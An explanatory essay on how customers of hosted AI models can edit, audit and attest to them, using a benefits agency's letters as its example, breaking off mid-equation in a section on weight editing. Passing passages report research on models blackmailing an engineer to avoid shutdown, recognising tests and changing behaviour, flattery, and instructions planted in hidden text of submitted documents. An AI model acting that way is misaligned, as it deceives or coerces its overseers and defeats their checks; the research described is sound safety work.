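# What makes AI systems governable: editing, auditing and attesting to models, and why vendors may not offer these powers

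## Who can change, examine and vouch for a bought model

Governability is the degree to which the people answerable for a system can learn what it does, change it, stop it and show others that they have. This is difficult when one organisation relies on an AI model that another built. Most organisations that use a large language model, a program that produces text after learning from very large collections of writing, buy access to it from a vendor, which has usually developed the model too. The organisation that uses the model is the customer, or the deployer in EU law. The customer answers to its clients, its regulator and the courts for what the model produces, while the vendor usually holds the means to change the model, examine it and prove which version ran.

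In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, the last of which gave "governable" a narrower official meaning. *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* commits the department to building systems so that it can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. Auditing fell under a separate principle, "traceable", and none of the five dealt with proof to outsiders. The principles' standing is now less clear. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, still described them in its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) as the basis of the department's approach. But the department's AI strategy of January 2026 does not mention ethical use, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy*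 (2026). GAO says the strategy also favours models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Vendors write those policies, so the department, a very large customer, was trying to take back a power that its suppliers held.

A benefits agency might use a hosted model, one that runs on the vendor's or a cloud provider's machines, to draft one million letters a year telling claimants what it has decided and why. If staff find that some letters give claimants 14 days to appeal when the law allows 28, the agency has to correct this. It must also be able to show that two people in the same circumstances get the same reasons and the same account of their rights. And if a claimant takes a letter to court, the agency must be able to tell the judge which model wrote it.

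### Why nobody can simply correct the line

An engineer can correct a wrong deadline in an ordinary program by rewriting a line of source code, but a language model has no such line because its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers that no person wrote. During training, software gives the model some text, compares its prediction of what comes next with the actual continuation, and adjusts the weights to make that continuation slightly more probable. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text, and further training on examples and graded answers turns the model into an assistant. When the finished model runs, the computer converts the request into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers, and calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The choice is usually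 partly random, so the same request can produce different responses.

The tendency to write "14 days" therefore comes from very many numbers, which also helped produce other sentences that were correct. Someone who has the weights can study and alter them with special tools, but cannot read them as a programmer reads code.

A vendor's published rules state how its models should behave, but unlike code, they don't determine what the models do. OpenAI, which sells access to the GPT models, publishes its rules in a long document called the Model Spec. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company calls the document a target and concedes that its models do not yet fully meet it. Training may lag behind changes to the document or accidentally teach something that contradicts it, and no training covers every situation a model meets in use. A model can also give the right answers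 in training for the wrong reasons, then go wrong when circumstances change. Reading the rules is useful because it shows a customer what the vendor is aiming for, but the customer still has to check what the model does.

### The path of a request

For each letter, the agency's own software assembles a request from the agency's standing instructions (the tone, the layout, a summary of the law), the facts of the case and the name of the model it wants. The agency can see and change all of this, which gives it most of its everyday influence over the letters. Claimants may also have some influence if the request includes documents they sent in. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026), which presents a design for public bodies that score grant applications, lists white text, file metadata and hidden comments among the places where an applicant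 could plant instructions to the model.

The request then crosses the internet encrypted, and the agency sees nothing more until an answer comes back. The vendor identifies the account, meters its use and usually keeps a copy. By default, OpenAI stores prompts and responses for up to 30 days in logs that it uses to detect abuse. Approved customers can keep their content out of these logs, but OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw this option for particular models with advance notice. In some of those cases, its staff may read content that its automated checks have flagged. Under its *Covered Models* policy, Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, keeps prompts and responses from its most capable models for at least 30 days, even when the customer reaches them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It has offered some eligible customers a temporary exemption. At a million letters a year, 30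 days of logs would cover about 82,000 letters. A dispute may well reach court after the vendor has deleted its copy, so an agency that wants the record has to keep its own.

The vendor's instructions outrank the agency's. OpenAI, for example, sets hard rules, mostly prohibitions, that neither customers nor users can override, and defaults, such as tone, that they can. A vendor trains its models to follow rules like these and can also place its own text ahead of the customer's instructions. Only the vendor can change the rules or the added text, and the customer sees as much of either as the vendor chooses to publish.

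Filters check the request before the model answers and may check the answer too. They are often separate, smaller models that look for prohibited content. Vendors differ in how far they let customers adjust these filters. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared what four large suppliers documented in May 2026. Amazon sold a filter layer that customers configure. Google let customers set thresholds for four categories of harm but kept some filters fixed. OpenAI offered a free checking service that customers call themselves, and Anthropic enforced its policy on its own servers.

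A filter can also change which model writes the letter. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request produces a normal response with a refusal marker, not an error, and the response may contain no text. Software that checked only for errors could send a blank letter to the printer. The customer can arrange in advance for blocked requests to go to another model. If the customer leaves the choice to Anthropic, the vendor picks the substitute according to the type of refusal. For about an hour afterwards, requests in the same conversation may go straight to the substitute. Each response names the model that answered, and UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has built its testing software to record this for every answer. The filter categories that Anthropic names include hacking and dangerous biology,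 so a benefits letter should seldom trigger one, though the company warns that harmless work sometimes does.

The model itself runs on processors outside the agency's control. The vendor can inspect the weights or replace them with a new version, but the agency can do neither. Some models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but the customer sees only what the vendor passes on. Ansari found that OpenAI passed on a summary. This matters to company boards, the technology executive Kostakis Bouzoukas argues in *Governing Supply Chains for AI Systems* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, because a supplier's update to a model or its controls can change how a product behaves even when the customer has shipped no new code. Each company may hold only some of the facts needed to explain the change.

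Finally, the draft returns to the agency, which can read, correct, hold back or discard it before mailing anything. The agency can also stop sending requests. It can therefore do much of what the Defense Department meant by "disengage", if it has another way to produce about 2,700 letters a day.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. If the agency runs such a model on its own machines, it controls most of this path. No vendor keeps a log, no outside instructions rank above the agency's, and the only filters are those the agency installs. The weights stay the same unless the agency trains the model further or replaces it, and the agency can record exactly which file it used. It cannot change the developer's original choice of training data and methods, and the developer may have published little about either.

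An agency that runs the model itself also takes over the vendor's duties, including the safeguards, which are the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Ansari notes that further training can remove the safeguards inside a model, though controls around it can remain. If the agency rents its machines from a cloud provider, an operator with deep enough access could read the weights or the claimants' data. Bicakci proposes to reduce this threat with a secure enclave, a part of a processor that isolates a program and signs a statement of what it is running. Bicakci also observes that when an agency runs its own model, it and the model provider become a single party. This makes it simpler to decide whom to trust, but it may not reassure a claimant in dispute with the agency, because the agency wrote the letter and now also controls all the evidence about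 it.

### Editing, auditing and attestation

Editing means changing a chosen aspect of a model's behaviour while leaving the rest as it was. After a successful edit, the agency's letters would give 28 days in every case where that is the legal period, however the case file is worded, and the paragraphs on housing costs would stay the same. Methods range from adding a sentence to the standing instructions to changing the model's weights.

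Auditing means examining a model, and how its makers built it and its operators run it, against a stated claim or standard. The agency might take a thousand case files, change only the claimant's name in each, and check the two sets of letters against the rule that like cases get like treatment. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability from transparency and explainability, which people often confuse with it. A system is transparent if information about it is available, and explainable if people can understand how it works. It can be auditable without being fully either, if an independent examiner has enough logs, documents and access to test it against the standard. Independence matters because, according to the paper, outsiders tend not to regard an organisation's audit of itself as credible.

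Attestation is evidence that a stated model, version or process produced a result, in a form a third party can check. Suppose each letter came with a signed record containing a hash of the model's weights. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. An expert for the court could compare the hash in the record with that of the model the agency claims to have used, without taking the agency's word for it.

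Not every use needs all three powers, and vendors have reasons to withhold some of them. What a customer can do depends first on its access to the model.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts that access by what an auditor can reach. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. The agency has this access to its hosted model, and it is enough for the test with changed names. White-box access also lets an auditor inspect the weights and the model's internal activity and run modified copies. The auditor can then search systematically for inputs that cause failures, or retrain a copy to find out whether it has harmful abilities that ordinary questions do not bring out. Outside-the-box access covers documents, training data, code, logs and staff. An auditor with the training data could look there for the source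 of the wrong deadline.

Outside-the-box access and white-box access can be granted separately. An agency that downloads an open-weight model gets the weights but perhaps hardly any documents, while a vendor could open its records to an auditor and withhold the weights. Casper and colleagues describe one intermediate arrangement, in which auditors can run any analysis they like on the vendor's model but cannot copy its weights.

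They compare black-box testing to judging a piece of software without reading or modifying its source code. An examiner limited to this kind of testing cannot study the filters separately from the model. If letters to one group of claimants came back shorter or vaguer, the agency could detect the difference but might not be able to tell which part of the vendor's system caused it, or what to ask the vendor to fix.

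### Which model ran, and how it behaves

Attestation can prove less than the word suggests. In the grant-scoring design, the signed record covers the document as the applicant sent it, the cleaned-up version given to the model, the model and scoring rules used, and the output. Bicakci writes, "Remote attestation does not certify that the model made a good decision." A letter could carry valid proof of its origin and still wrongly give the claimant 14 days.

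An audit has the opposite weakness. It may show that a model treated claimants alike in a thousand test cases, but that is little help in court if nobody can show that the same model wrote the disputed letter. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a design that combines auditing with attestation. The auditor's tests run inside a secure enclave, which ties the published results to hashes of the weights and the test code, and users can later check that the model answering them is the one the auditor examined. The results would still cover only the tests the auditor chose to run, so how the model will handle an unusual case remains a prediction.

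In May 2026, none of the four suppliers in Ansari's comparison offered enclave attestation through the ordinary interface to its models, although Google and Amazon both sold secure enclaves as general computing infrastructure. An agency using one of those interfaces could give the judge its own copy of the request and the answer, along with the model name returned with the answer. The vendor supplies that name, and neither the agency nor the court could check it against the weights.

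## Deciding which powers a use requires

On one strict view, governing a system means being able to detect what it does wrong, correct it, and prove to others what happened. With an AI model, detection takes auditing, correction takes editing and proof takes attestation, so anyone who lacks these powers is not governing the model, whatever their policies are. The benefits agency can adjust its instructions, test the outputs and record the model name that the vendor returns, but it would fall well short of this standard because, for example, it cannot prove which model wrote a letter.

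### The argument that all three are necessary

Writers who lean towards this view usually defend one part of it. USC Viterbi's *Why Talk About AI Governance if AI Isn't Governable?* (2025) summarises the position of Mayank Kejriwal, a researcher at the University of Southern California who wants a national policy built on partnerships between universities and industry. The policy would aim to close the gap between rapid commercial deployment and the neglected fields of AI safety and interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. His proposal implies that part of the problem is unfinished science, which vendors could not provide even if they wanted to.

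Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue in *Interpretability as Alignment* that assurance should be based on interpretability. They say that auditors, certifiers, insurers and buyers need evidence about what causes a model's behaviour, and that training a model to give approved answers changes the answers but does not show whether the process behind them is sound. If a model were built for inspection, a regulator could trace a decision to the internal components that produced it and check them against anti-discrimination rules. They acknowledge that this is far off because a single unit inside a model often responds to several unrelated things, more than one explanation may fit the same behaviour, and some of the main tools do not yet work on the largest models. They also warn of "explanation theater", persuasive accounts of a model's workings that fail under scrutiny and could give an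 audit false authority.

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader version, which concerns states rather than customers in general. It lists six things a governing institution must be able to do with digital systems: use them, understand them, inspect them independently, contest what their operators claim, enforce standards, and adapt as the systems change. A formal right to do these things does not count if the institution cannot exercise it. The paper points out that the Basel II banking rules required large international banks to disclose their internal risk models, but regulators lacked the skill to judge whether the models worked as claimed, and the 2008 financial crisis exposed this weakness. An agency with a contractual right to inspect an AI model but nobody able to do it would be in much the same position.

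If the strict view requires a reliable understanding of a model's internals, it implies that nobody governs any large model today, including the companies that build them. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* describes one central task, using interpretability to show that a model contains no dangerous mechanisms, as largely unsolved even when the weights are public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* cites a 2025 industry projection that reliably understanding model internals could take five to ten years. Defenders of the strict view can accept that nobody governs these models, or they can settle for weaker kinds of auditing, such as testing outputs and inspecting records. If they settle, they have to say which kind is enough, and that depends on what the model is for.

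### The case for approving a use instead

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue that society should license particular uses of AI based on outside checks, rather than wait until someone can explain the model. They accept that evidence about a model's internals is valuable, but think it is a fallacy to make that evidence the deciding condition.

They argue in part that a model's ability varies sharply between tasks that look alike. In a field experiment they cite, AI helped consultants work faster and better on many tasks, but on one complex managerial problem, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer than those who worked without it. Approving a model as a whole could therefore include tasks it does badly. A model might draft housing letters well and disability letters badly, and knowing its internal structure would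 not by itself tell the agency which tasks to approve.

The rest of the argument depends on how institutions treat human experts. A hospital lets a surgeon operate if it has evidence that she is competent in a defined role, and it monitors her results. It doesn't need a theory of her brain. Patients can sue her, and a professional body can take away her licence. Government offices are treated similarly. Even before the benefits agency bought a model, its minister could not directly observe how its caseworkers thought. *On Humphreys Opacity, Reverse Engineering and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026) observes that bureaucracies are also opaque, and that governments built institutions to monitor and audit them.

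Konrad and colleagues turn this into six conditions. The approval must cover a stated use, outsiders must be able to check the outputs, and someone must monitor the system after release. A named party must answer for the system, the people affected must be able to get reasons and appeal, and there must be a plan, made in advance, for withdrawing it. Each condition scores 1 if the deployment meets and documents it, and 0 if not. The overall score is the lowest of the six, so a single zero blocks approval. An overall score of 1 only allows the responsible institution to consider the use.

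Their closest parallel to the benefits letters is American credit law, which requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. They rate it high for reasons, appeals and a responsible party, but low for monitoring, because the public usually cannot see whether a lender's model is drifting. They also rate medicine low for monitoring, citing a 2024 review of 692 AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The review found a forward-looking study of performance after release in the documents of only 62 devices.

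They answer the claim that only inspection could reveal a model with hidden aims by conceding that inspection may be the most direct way to find such aims, but denying that finding a problem amounts to controlling it. In one clinical study, the rate at which researchers could detect signs of a hazard in a model's internal activity was 53 percentage points higher than the rate at which the model's answers reflected them. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* goes further and rejects the whole project of reverse-engineering models, which people have worked on for more than a decade.

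The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Konrad and colleagues want auditing for every consequential use, since outside checking and continued monitoring are forms of auditing, but they do not think white-box access should be a general requirement. They rely on withdrawal where the strict argument relies on editing, and their six conditions do not include attestation.

### Control outside the model

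Other writers look for control in the organisation and society around the model. Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* compares the narrow focus on models with the response to Hurricane Katrina. The levee failure led to a $14.5 billion flood-control system, although weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. The essay recommends that organisations using AI assess the risks of each use with help from outside experts in the field. For the agency, a wrong deadline does the most harm when the claimant has no adviser, the telephone line is busy and the tribunal refuses late appeals. Improving any of these conditions would reduce the harm without changing the model.

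Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that tools, added software and extra computing time can give a system abilities that its developer did not find when testing the model alone. They therefore recommend keeping controls on models and also governing the finished systems, the companies and the cloud services.

Liability gives control to courts and insurers. It gives the agency and its vendor a reason to prevent errors and may compensate the people harmed, but a claimant who never learns that she had 28 days will not sue. A claimant who does sue will need records, and insurers also need evidence. According to *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), current AI audits are usually ad hoc, commissioned by the vendor and without legal or financial force.

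The power to stop using a model has a similar gap, because it does nothing about an error that no one has found. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) builds on the Defense Department's principle and proposes tests that assume the model is unreliable and nobody has noticed. Evaluators then check whether the surrounding measures would still prevent harm, which is useful for the agency to know.

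### Doctors, medicines and aircraft

The comparison with licensed experts works when other people can judge the results. An experienced caseworker can tell whether the reasons in a letter are right, much as one surgeon can review another's work. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that all oversight depends on this ability to evaluate independently, and that the ability weakens as systems become more capable than their overseers. Recent models can sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour, and full access to their weights and training records does not solve this. Rost offers the pattern as a hypothesis drawn from six cases. It is less of a concern for benefits letters, which staff can check against the law and the file, than for work that nobody at the customer could do or assess.

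Medicines are in one way a closer match to AI systems than doctors are, because every pill in a batch is meant to be the same. Doctors have prescribed effective drugs for decades without knowing exactly how they worked, relying on trials and reports of side effects. But a manufacturer cannot alter the pills already in a patient's cupboard. Aircraft fit Konrad and colleagues' argument less well, because engineers understand the parts and regulators approve the design. *AI Deployment Authorisation* notes that AI has no equivalent of the airworthiness certificate.

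All three comparisons fail when a vendor replaces a model quickly and without telling anyone. A surgeon who passes her examinations on Monday is the same surgeon on Tuesday, but a hosted model may have new weights or filters behind the same name. Such changes have already spoiled research. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) reports that the algorithm examined in a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook changed without notice during the study. For medical devices that evolve after they go on sale, the FDA has a change control plan set in advance, which Rost describes as a novel mechanism. Without something similar, the agency's test results may describe a model that no longer exists. Monitoring would catch some changes, but only after letters had gone out. A licence means little unless the holder is identifiable, so the case for licensing uses depends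 on some form of attestation, or at least on a fixed version and reliable notice of changes.

The comparison also fails because copies of a model make the same mistakes. If 500 caseworkers wrote the agency's million letters, each would write 2,000 a year, and one who misunderstood the appeal rules would mislead at most 2,000 people before a colleague or supervisor noticed. If the model misunderstood the rules, the error could affect every letter of that type from the first day. A second copy may not catch the error, since it is likely to share it. Goemans and colleagues use the term monoculture for the larger danger that when one or a few models dominate, their subtle flaws appear everywhere. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model became excessively flattering in public use.

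Using identical copies of one model does have advantages. The agency can test the model on 10,000 old case files before letting it write to any claimant, which no employer could ask of a new caseworker, and one successful correction applies to every copy.

### Who has to hold the power

The strict argument leaves open who must be able to audit, edit and attest. It could mean that the customer must hold each power itself, that some accountable party must hold it, or that an equivalent control is enough.

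*TEAS* (2026), a proposed standard for AI in education, comes closest to giving the power to customers. It proposes that schools and colleges be able to inspect and certify a system's knowledge and reasoning through independent processes, not only through an interface the vendor controls. But if every customer needed every power, few organisations could responsibly use a hosted model. Many would also gain little from having these powers. A small school district with the weights but no specialist would be no better placed than the Basel II regulators were.

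It is more plausible to require that someone accountable holds each power. Farley and Lansang (2025) draw on financial auditing to call for audits that the government mandates and oversees, and that professionals carry out to established standards. Sawaf (2026) argues in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* that governance fails when it is structurally tied to the entity it is meant to govern, so by that argument the vendor's own examination would not be enough. This objection applies strongly to a vendor auditing itself, but much less to a vendor editing its own model, because the vendor has the weights and the expertise. If the vendor does the editing, the customer needs a way to make it act in time. An agency that finds a fault on Tuesday benefits little from the vendor's power to edit if the vendor schedules the fix for the spring.

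Accepting an equivalent control is the most sensible reading, because each power exists to fulfill a duty and other means sometimes fulfill it better, but it is also the easiest reading to abuse. Courts in Wisconsin may consider scores from COMPAS, a proprietary program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The state's supreme court could not verify the method, so it required written warnings and barred judges from using the score as the deciding factor in a sentence. Rost notes that anyone with statistical training could have assessed the program if given access, but trade secrecy prevented it. A judge who reads the warnings knows to be careful and is accountable for the sentence, but she still cannot tell which scores are wrong.

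A substitute therefore has to work before the harm is done, or while someone can still undo it, and its evidence must not come only from the party being examined. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that governments buying AI need information for due diligence, but that transparency often needs separate means of verification. Ansari found two vendors reporting results from capability tests of their models, and classed these reports as descriptive, not independent attestation. They may help a buyer choose between models, but they cannot settle a dispute about whether the vendor tested properly.

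A substitute for a power can look adequate but detect faults too late. Suppose a fault appears in one letter in 1,000, and staff read 100 randomly chosen letters a week and always recognise the fault when they see it. They have about a 10 per cent chance of finding it in any week, so it takes them ten weeks on average. By then the agency has posted some 190,000 letters, about 190 of them faulty. Reading every letter would avoid this, but at two minutes each it would take about 33,000 hours a year, or roughly 20 full-time staff, who would also need the authority to reject drafts. Engin and colleagues call it nominal oversight when a person reviews outputs without the capacity or authority to contest them.

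### From duties to powers

The customer can work out which powers it needs by first listing its duties to the people it owes something to, each stated as a result for them. For example, it would list "claimants know how long they have to appeal" rather than "audit the model every quarter", which is only one possible means. It then considers how to meet each duty, starting with controls outside the model. If these are not enough, it identifies the missing power and the lowest level of access that would be sufficient. Finally, it decides who must hold that power and how fast they must be able to use it.

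The customer should decide which powers it needs before it buys. Engin and colleagues argue that an institution that cannot specify what it needs in procurement and challenge the supplier's claims has already lost its ability to govern. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring two things before choosing a model that will take actions by itself: whether it gives a detectable warning before it goes wrong, and how well it responds to correction. Models that score well on ordinary tests may do badly on both.

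For the benefits agency, the list might look like this.

| Duty | What would discharge it | Power needed over the model | Who must hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell claimants the correct time to appeal | Agency software inserts the legal period and blocks any draft that gives another | None | Agency |
| Give the true reasons for a decision | Reasons taken from the case file; staff compare drafts with files | Editing, through the standing instructions | Agency |
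| Treat like cases alike | Paired tests before use and after each change, with outside review | Auditing with black-box access, and notice of changes | Agency and an independent examiner; the vendor gives notice |
| Put right letters already sent | A searchable copy of every request and letter | None | Agency |
| Keep case files confidential | Evidence of what the vendor stores, who reads it and when it is deleted | Auditing with outside-the-box access | Independent auditor |
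| Tell a court which model wrote a letter | The agency's log; signed evidence if someone disputes the vendor's account | Attestation, in a dispute | Vendor supplies it; a third party checks it |
| Stop when letters go wrong | Agreed triggers, a named official and another way to write 2,700 letters a day | None | Agency |

The agency can fix the wrong deadline without editing the model, by having a few lines of ordinary software write that sentence instead. The software will get it right every time. The reasons for a decision are harder to handle this way because they differ from case to case. Clearer instructions to the model may be enough, but if errors persist, the agency may need to have the vendor change the model or switch to a different one.

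The agency depends on auditing most for its duty to treat claimants equally. It could remove names before sending a request and put them back afterwards, so that the model couldn't react to them. But an address, a medical condition or a phrase in a claimant's own statement may reveal much of what a name does, so the agency would still have to test for differences in treatment. If it found one, it could write the affected kinds of letter from templates. White-box access would help explain the difference, but the agency can do its duty without it as long as the templates work.

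The evidence a court needs depends on the question before it. To decide whether one letter misstated the law, the judge needs only the letter and the case file, whichever model wrote the letter. If the claimant says that a faulty version misled thousands of people between March and May, the agency must show which version wrote which letters. Its own log would be enough unless the claimant's lawyers distrusted the model names in it, in which case the agency would need attestation from the vendor.

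The list would be much more demanding if the model decided claims instead of explaining decisions that staff had made. The file would contain no independent reasons to compare with the letter, and an error could leave someone unable to pay her rent. Konrad and colleagues would not let AI make consequential decisions alone in a field where nobody has a sound way to check the outputs, but they would let it support a named person who decides.

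At the other end, suppose the agency's communications team asks the same hosted model for headline ideas for the staff newsletter. The team must not print anything false or offensive, and an editor can ensure that by checking the suggestions before choosing one. If the vendor replaces the model overnight, the editor simply gets different suggestions to check. Nobody will need to prove in court which version proposed a headline. The team therefore needs no power over the model beyond being able to reject its suggestions. That would change if someone started pasting in colleagues' complaints for the model to summarise.

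## Changing what a model does

Ordinary software can put the correct deadline into the standard sentence of every letter, but the model may also mention the deadline elsewhere. A paragraph about missing documents, for example, might end by telling the claimant that she has two weeks to appeal. To prevent this, the agency has to change what the model writes. An extra line in the instructions may be enough. At the other extreme, the developer could retrain the model on different material. Methods that reach deeper into the model need more access to it, and a customer of a hosted model can use only the methods the vendor allows.

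### Instructions, documents and filters

The agency can add a sentence to its standing instructions saying the period is 28 days, or have its software find the relevant regulation and put the text in the request. Including the correct law in the request makes the model more likely to write "28 days", without altering its weights. The agency needs only black-box access, the change takes effect with the next letter, and it can be undone just as quickly. OpenAI used to store reusable instructions for its customers, but on its *Deprecations* page it scheduled that service to close on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move the text into their own software. An agency that does so can also keep a dated record of every instruction it has used.

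Instructions tend to fail only occasionally, which makes the failures hard to notice. If the new rule is 28 days but an old letter in the case file says "14 days", the model may repeat the wrong figure. It may also apply the new rule too widely and write "28 days" for a time limit that is still 14. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) lists inconsistent answers under conflicting updates and over-application among the general risks of changing what a model knows. Supplying a fact also does not guarantee that the model will use it in its reasoning. *CRANE* (2026), a study of models that reason about text and images, found that a method that puts the new fact in the request did not generalise beyond it.

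Filters also leave the model's weights unchanged. The agency can write its own filters and adjust those that some vendors supply. A filter can fail by letting bad drafts through or by stopping good ones, and when faults are rare, most of the drafts it stops may be good. Suppose one letter in 1,000 misstates the law, and a filter catches 95 per cent of these while wrongly stopping 2 per cent of the rest. In a year of one million letters, it would stop 950 faulty letters and nearly 20,000 correct ones, and miss 50 faulty ones. Staff would have to read about 57 stopped letters a day, of which two or three would be wrong, and they might well start approving them without checking them properly.

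Vendors' ready-made filters screen for harmful content, so they would not flag a wrong deadline. Vendors also change these filters. In October 2025, OpenAI withdrew an older family of moderation models and directed customers to a newer one. A customer that had set its thresholds on the old family would have had to test them again.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the usual form, in which the customer supplies prompts with correct responses. The agency might send 2,000 case files with letters that its best caseworkers approved. The training software then adjusts the weights to make those letters more probable. The agency gets a private variant of the model, which stays on the vendor's machines, so the agency never needs to see the weights.

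*Fine-tuning*, a guide to Microsoft's Foundry service, says that fine-tuning, unlike instructions, lets a customer use more examples than would fit in a request. It also makes answers cheaper and faster, because the examples no longer have to accompany every request. The service uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which represents the change to each large grid of weights as the product of two much smaller grids, so there are far fewer numbers to train.

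A fine-tuned model can learn unintended patterns from its examples. If every approved letter in the examples concerned an appeal, the model might put an appeal deadline in letters that should not have one. It might also write less well about benefits that the examples don't cover. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards too. These failures appear only when the agency tests the model on cases unlike the examples, since the model will usually do well on cases that resemble them.

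OpenAI is withdrawing its self-serve fine-tuning service. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model on the platform have been unable to start. On 2 July it shut out those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will be unable to create new ones. Existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models underneath them. It scheduled tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, for instance, to end on 23 October 2026. In a thread on the company's developer forum, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one user asked whether the money spent on a tuned model would be wasted once the underlying model was retired. The user also pointed out that GPT-4.1 variants were already the only models available for training on examples.

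### How far a trained correction carries

Anthropic has published detailed evidence on whether training a model out of one kind of bad behaviour improves it elsewhere. In earlier tests, its Claude models sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to remove this behaviour from an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They started with the obvious method, which was to generate thousands of similar dilemmas, keep about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well, and train the model on them. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent.

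They then changed the examples so that the assistant also explained why it was refusing, and the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1 per cent. But a model trained this way could pass the test and still behave badly elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never used blackmail, yet it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. The researchers call this kind of training risky because it removes little of the fault and makes it harder to detect.

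A less direct approach worked better. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. This matched the best earlier results with about 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 85 million, and the model did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Improvements of this kind lasted through later training.

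Despite these results, changing a model's behaviour is not yet routine. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developer intends, often generalises poorly. Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery, while largely preserving general ability. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The two studies are compatible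 because Chen and colleagues mainly tested whether a fix for deception would work on other tests of deception, whereas Kutasov and colleagues also looked for other kinds of misbehaviour.

A wrong deadline is much closer to the faults that Chen and colleagues addressed, because anyone can define and count it. If the agency's problem were that the model invented plausible law whenever it was unsure, training it on the right deadline would fix only the most visible error. Before deciding what to fix, the agency should therefore check whether the model also gets other rules wrong.

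### Steering internal activity

Steering changes the calculation while the model is running and leaves the weights unchanged. At each layer, the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, h. A researcher can run the model on two sets of texts that differ in one respect, such as formal and informal letters. Subtracting the average h for the informal letters from the average for the formal ones gives a direction, d. Adding a multiple of d during later runs, so that h becomes h + ad, pushes the model towards formality if the number a is positive and away from it if a is negative.

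Steering a model requires white-box access, which vendors have to their own models but users don't get through an ordinary interface to a hosted model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how a team at Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reduce its awareness that it was being tested. Models can change their behaviour when they recognise a test, so reducing this awareness can make the results more informative.

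Steering has little effect if it is too weak and makes the text repetitive or incoherent if it is too strong. Even at moderate strengths, the direction may change more than the intended quality, so that more formal letters also become longer or less sympathetic. Steering works better for a general tendency like tone than for a fact like the number of days someone has to appeal.

### Editing one fact in the weights

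A direct edit calculates new values for selected weights instead of training the model on many examples. The best-known early method comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). The researchers first looked for where a model recalls a fact. Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, correctly continues with "Seattle". The researchers added random noise to the numbers representing "The Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. They then ran the model again with the noise, restored the original internal activity at one place, and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

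Over 1,000 facts, the noise reduced the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activity in one middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, mattered most there. Meng and colleagues concluded that these blocks work somewhat like a lookup table, in which the subject's name is the key and the block returns a value representing what the model knows about the subject.

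Part of such a block is a matrix, a grid of weights that turns one list of numbers into another. To make the model associate the Space Needle with Paris, the method replaces the matrix W with a new one, W′:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

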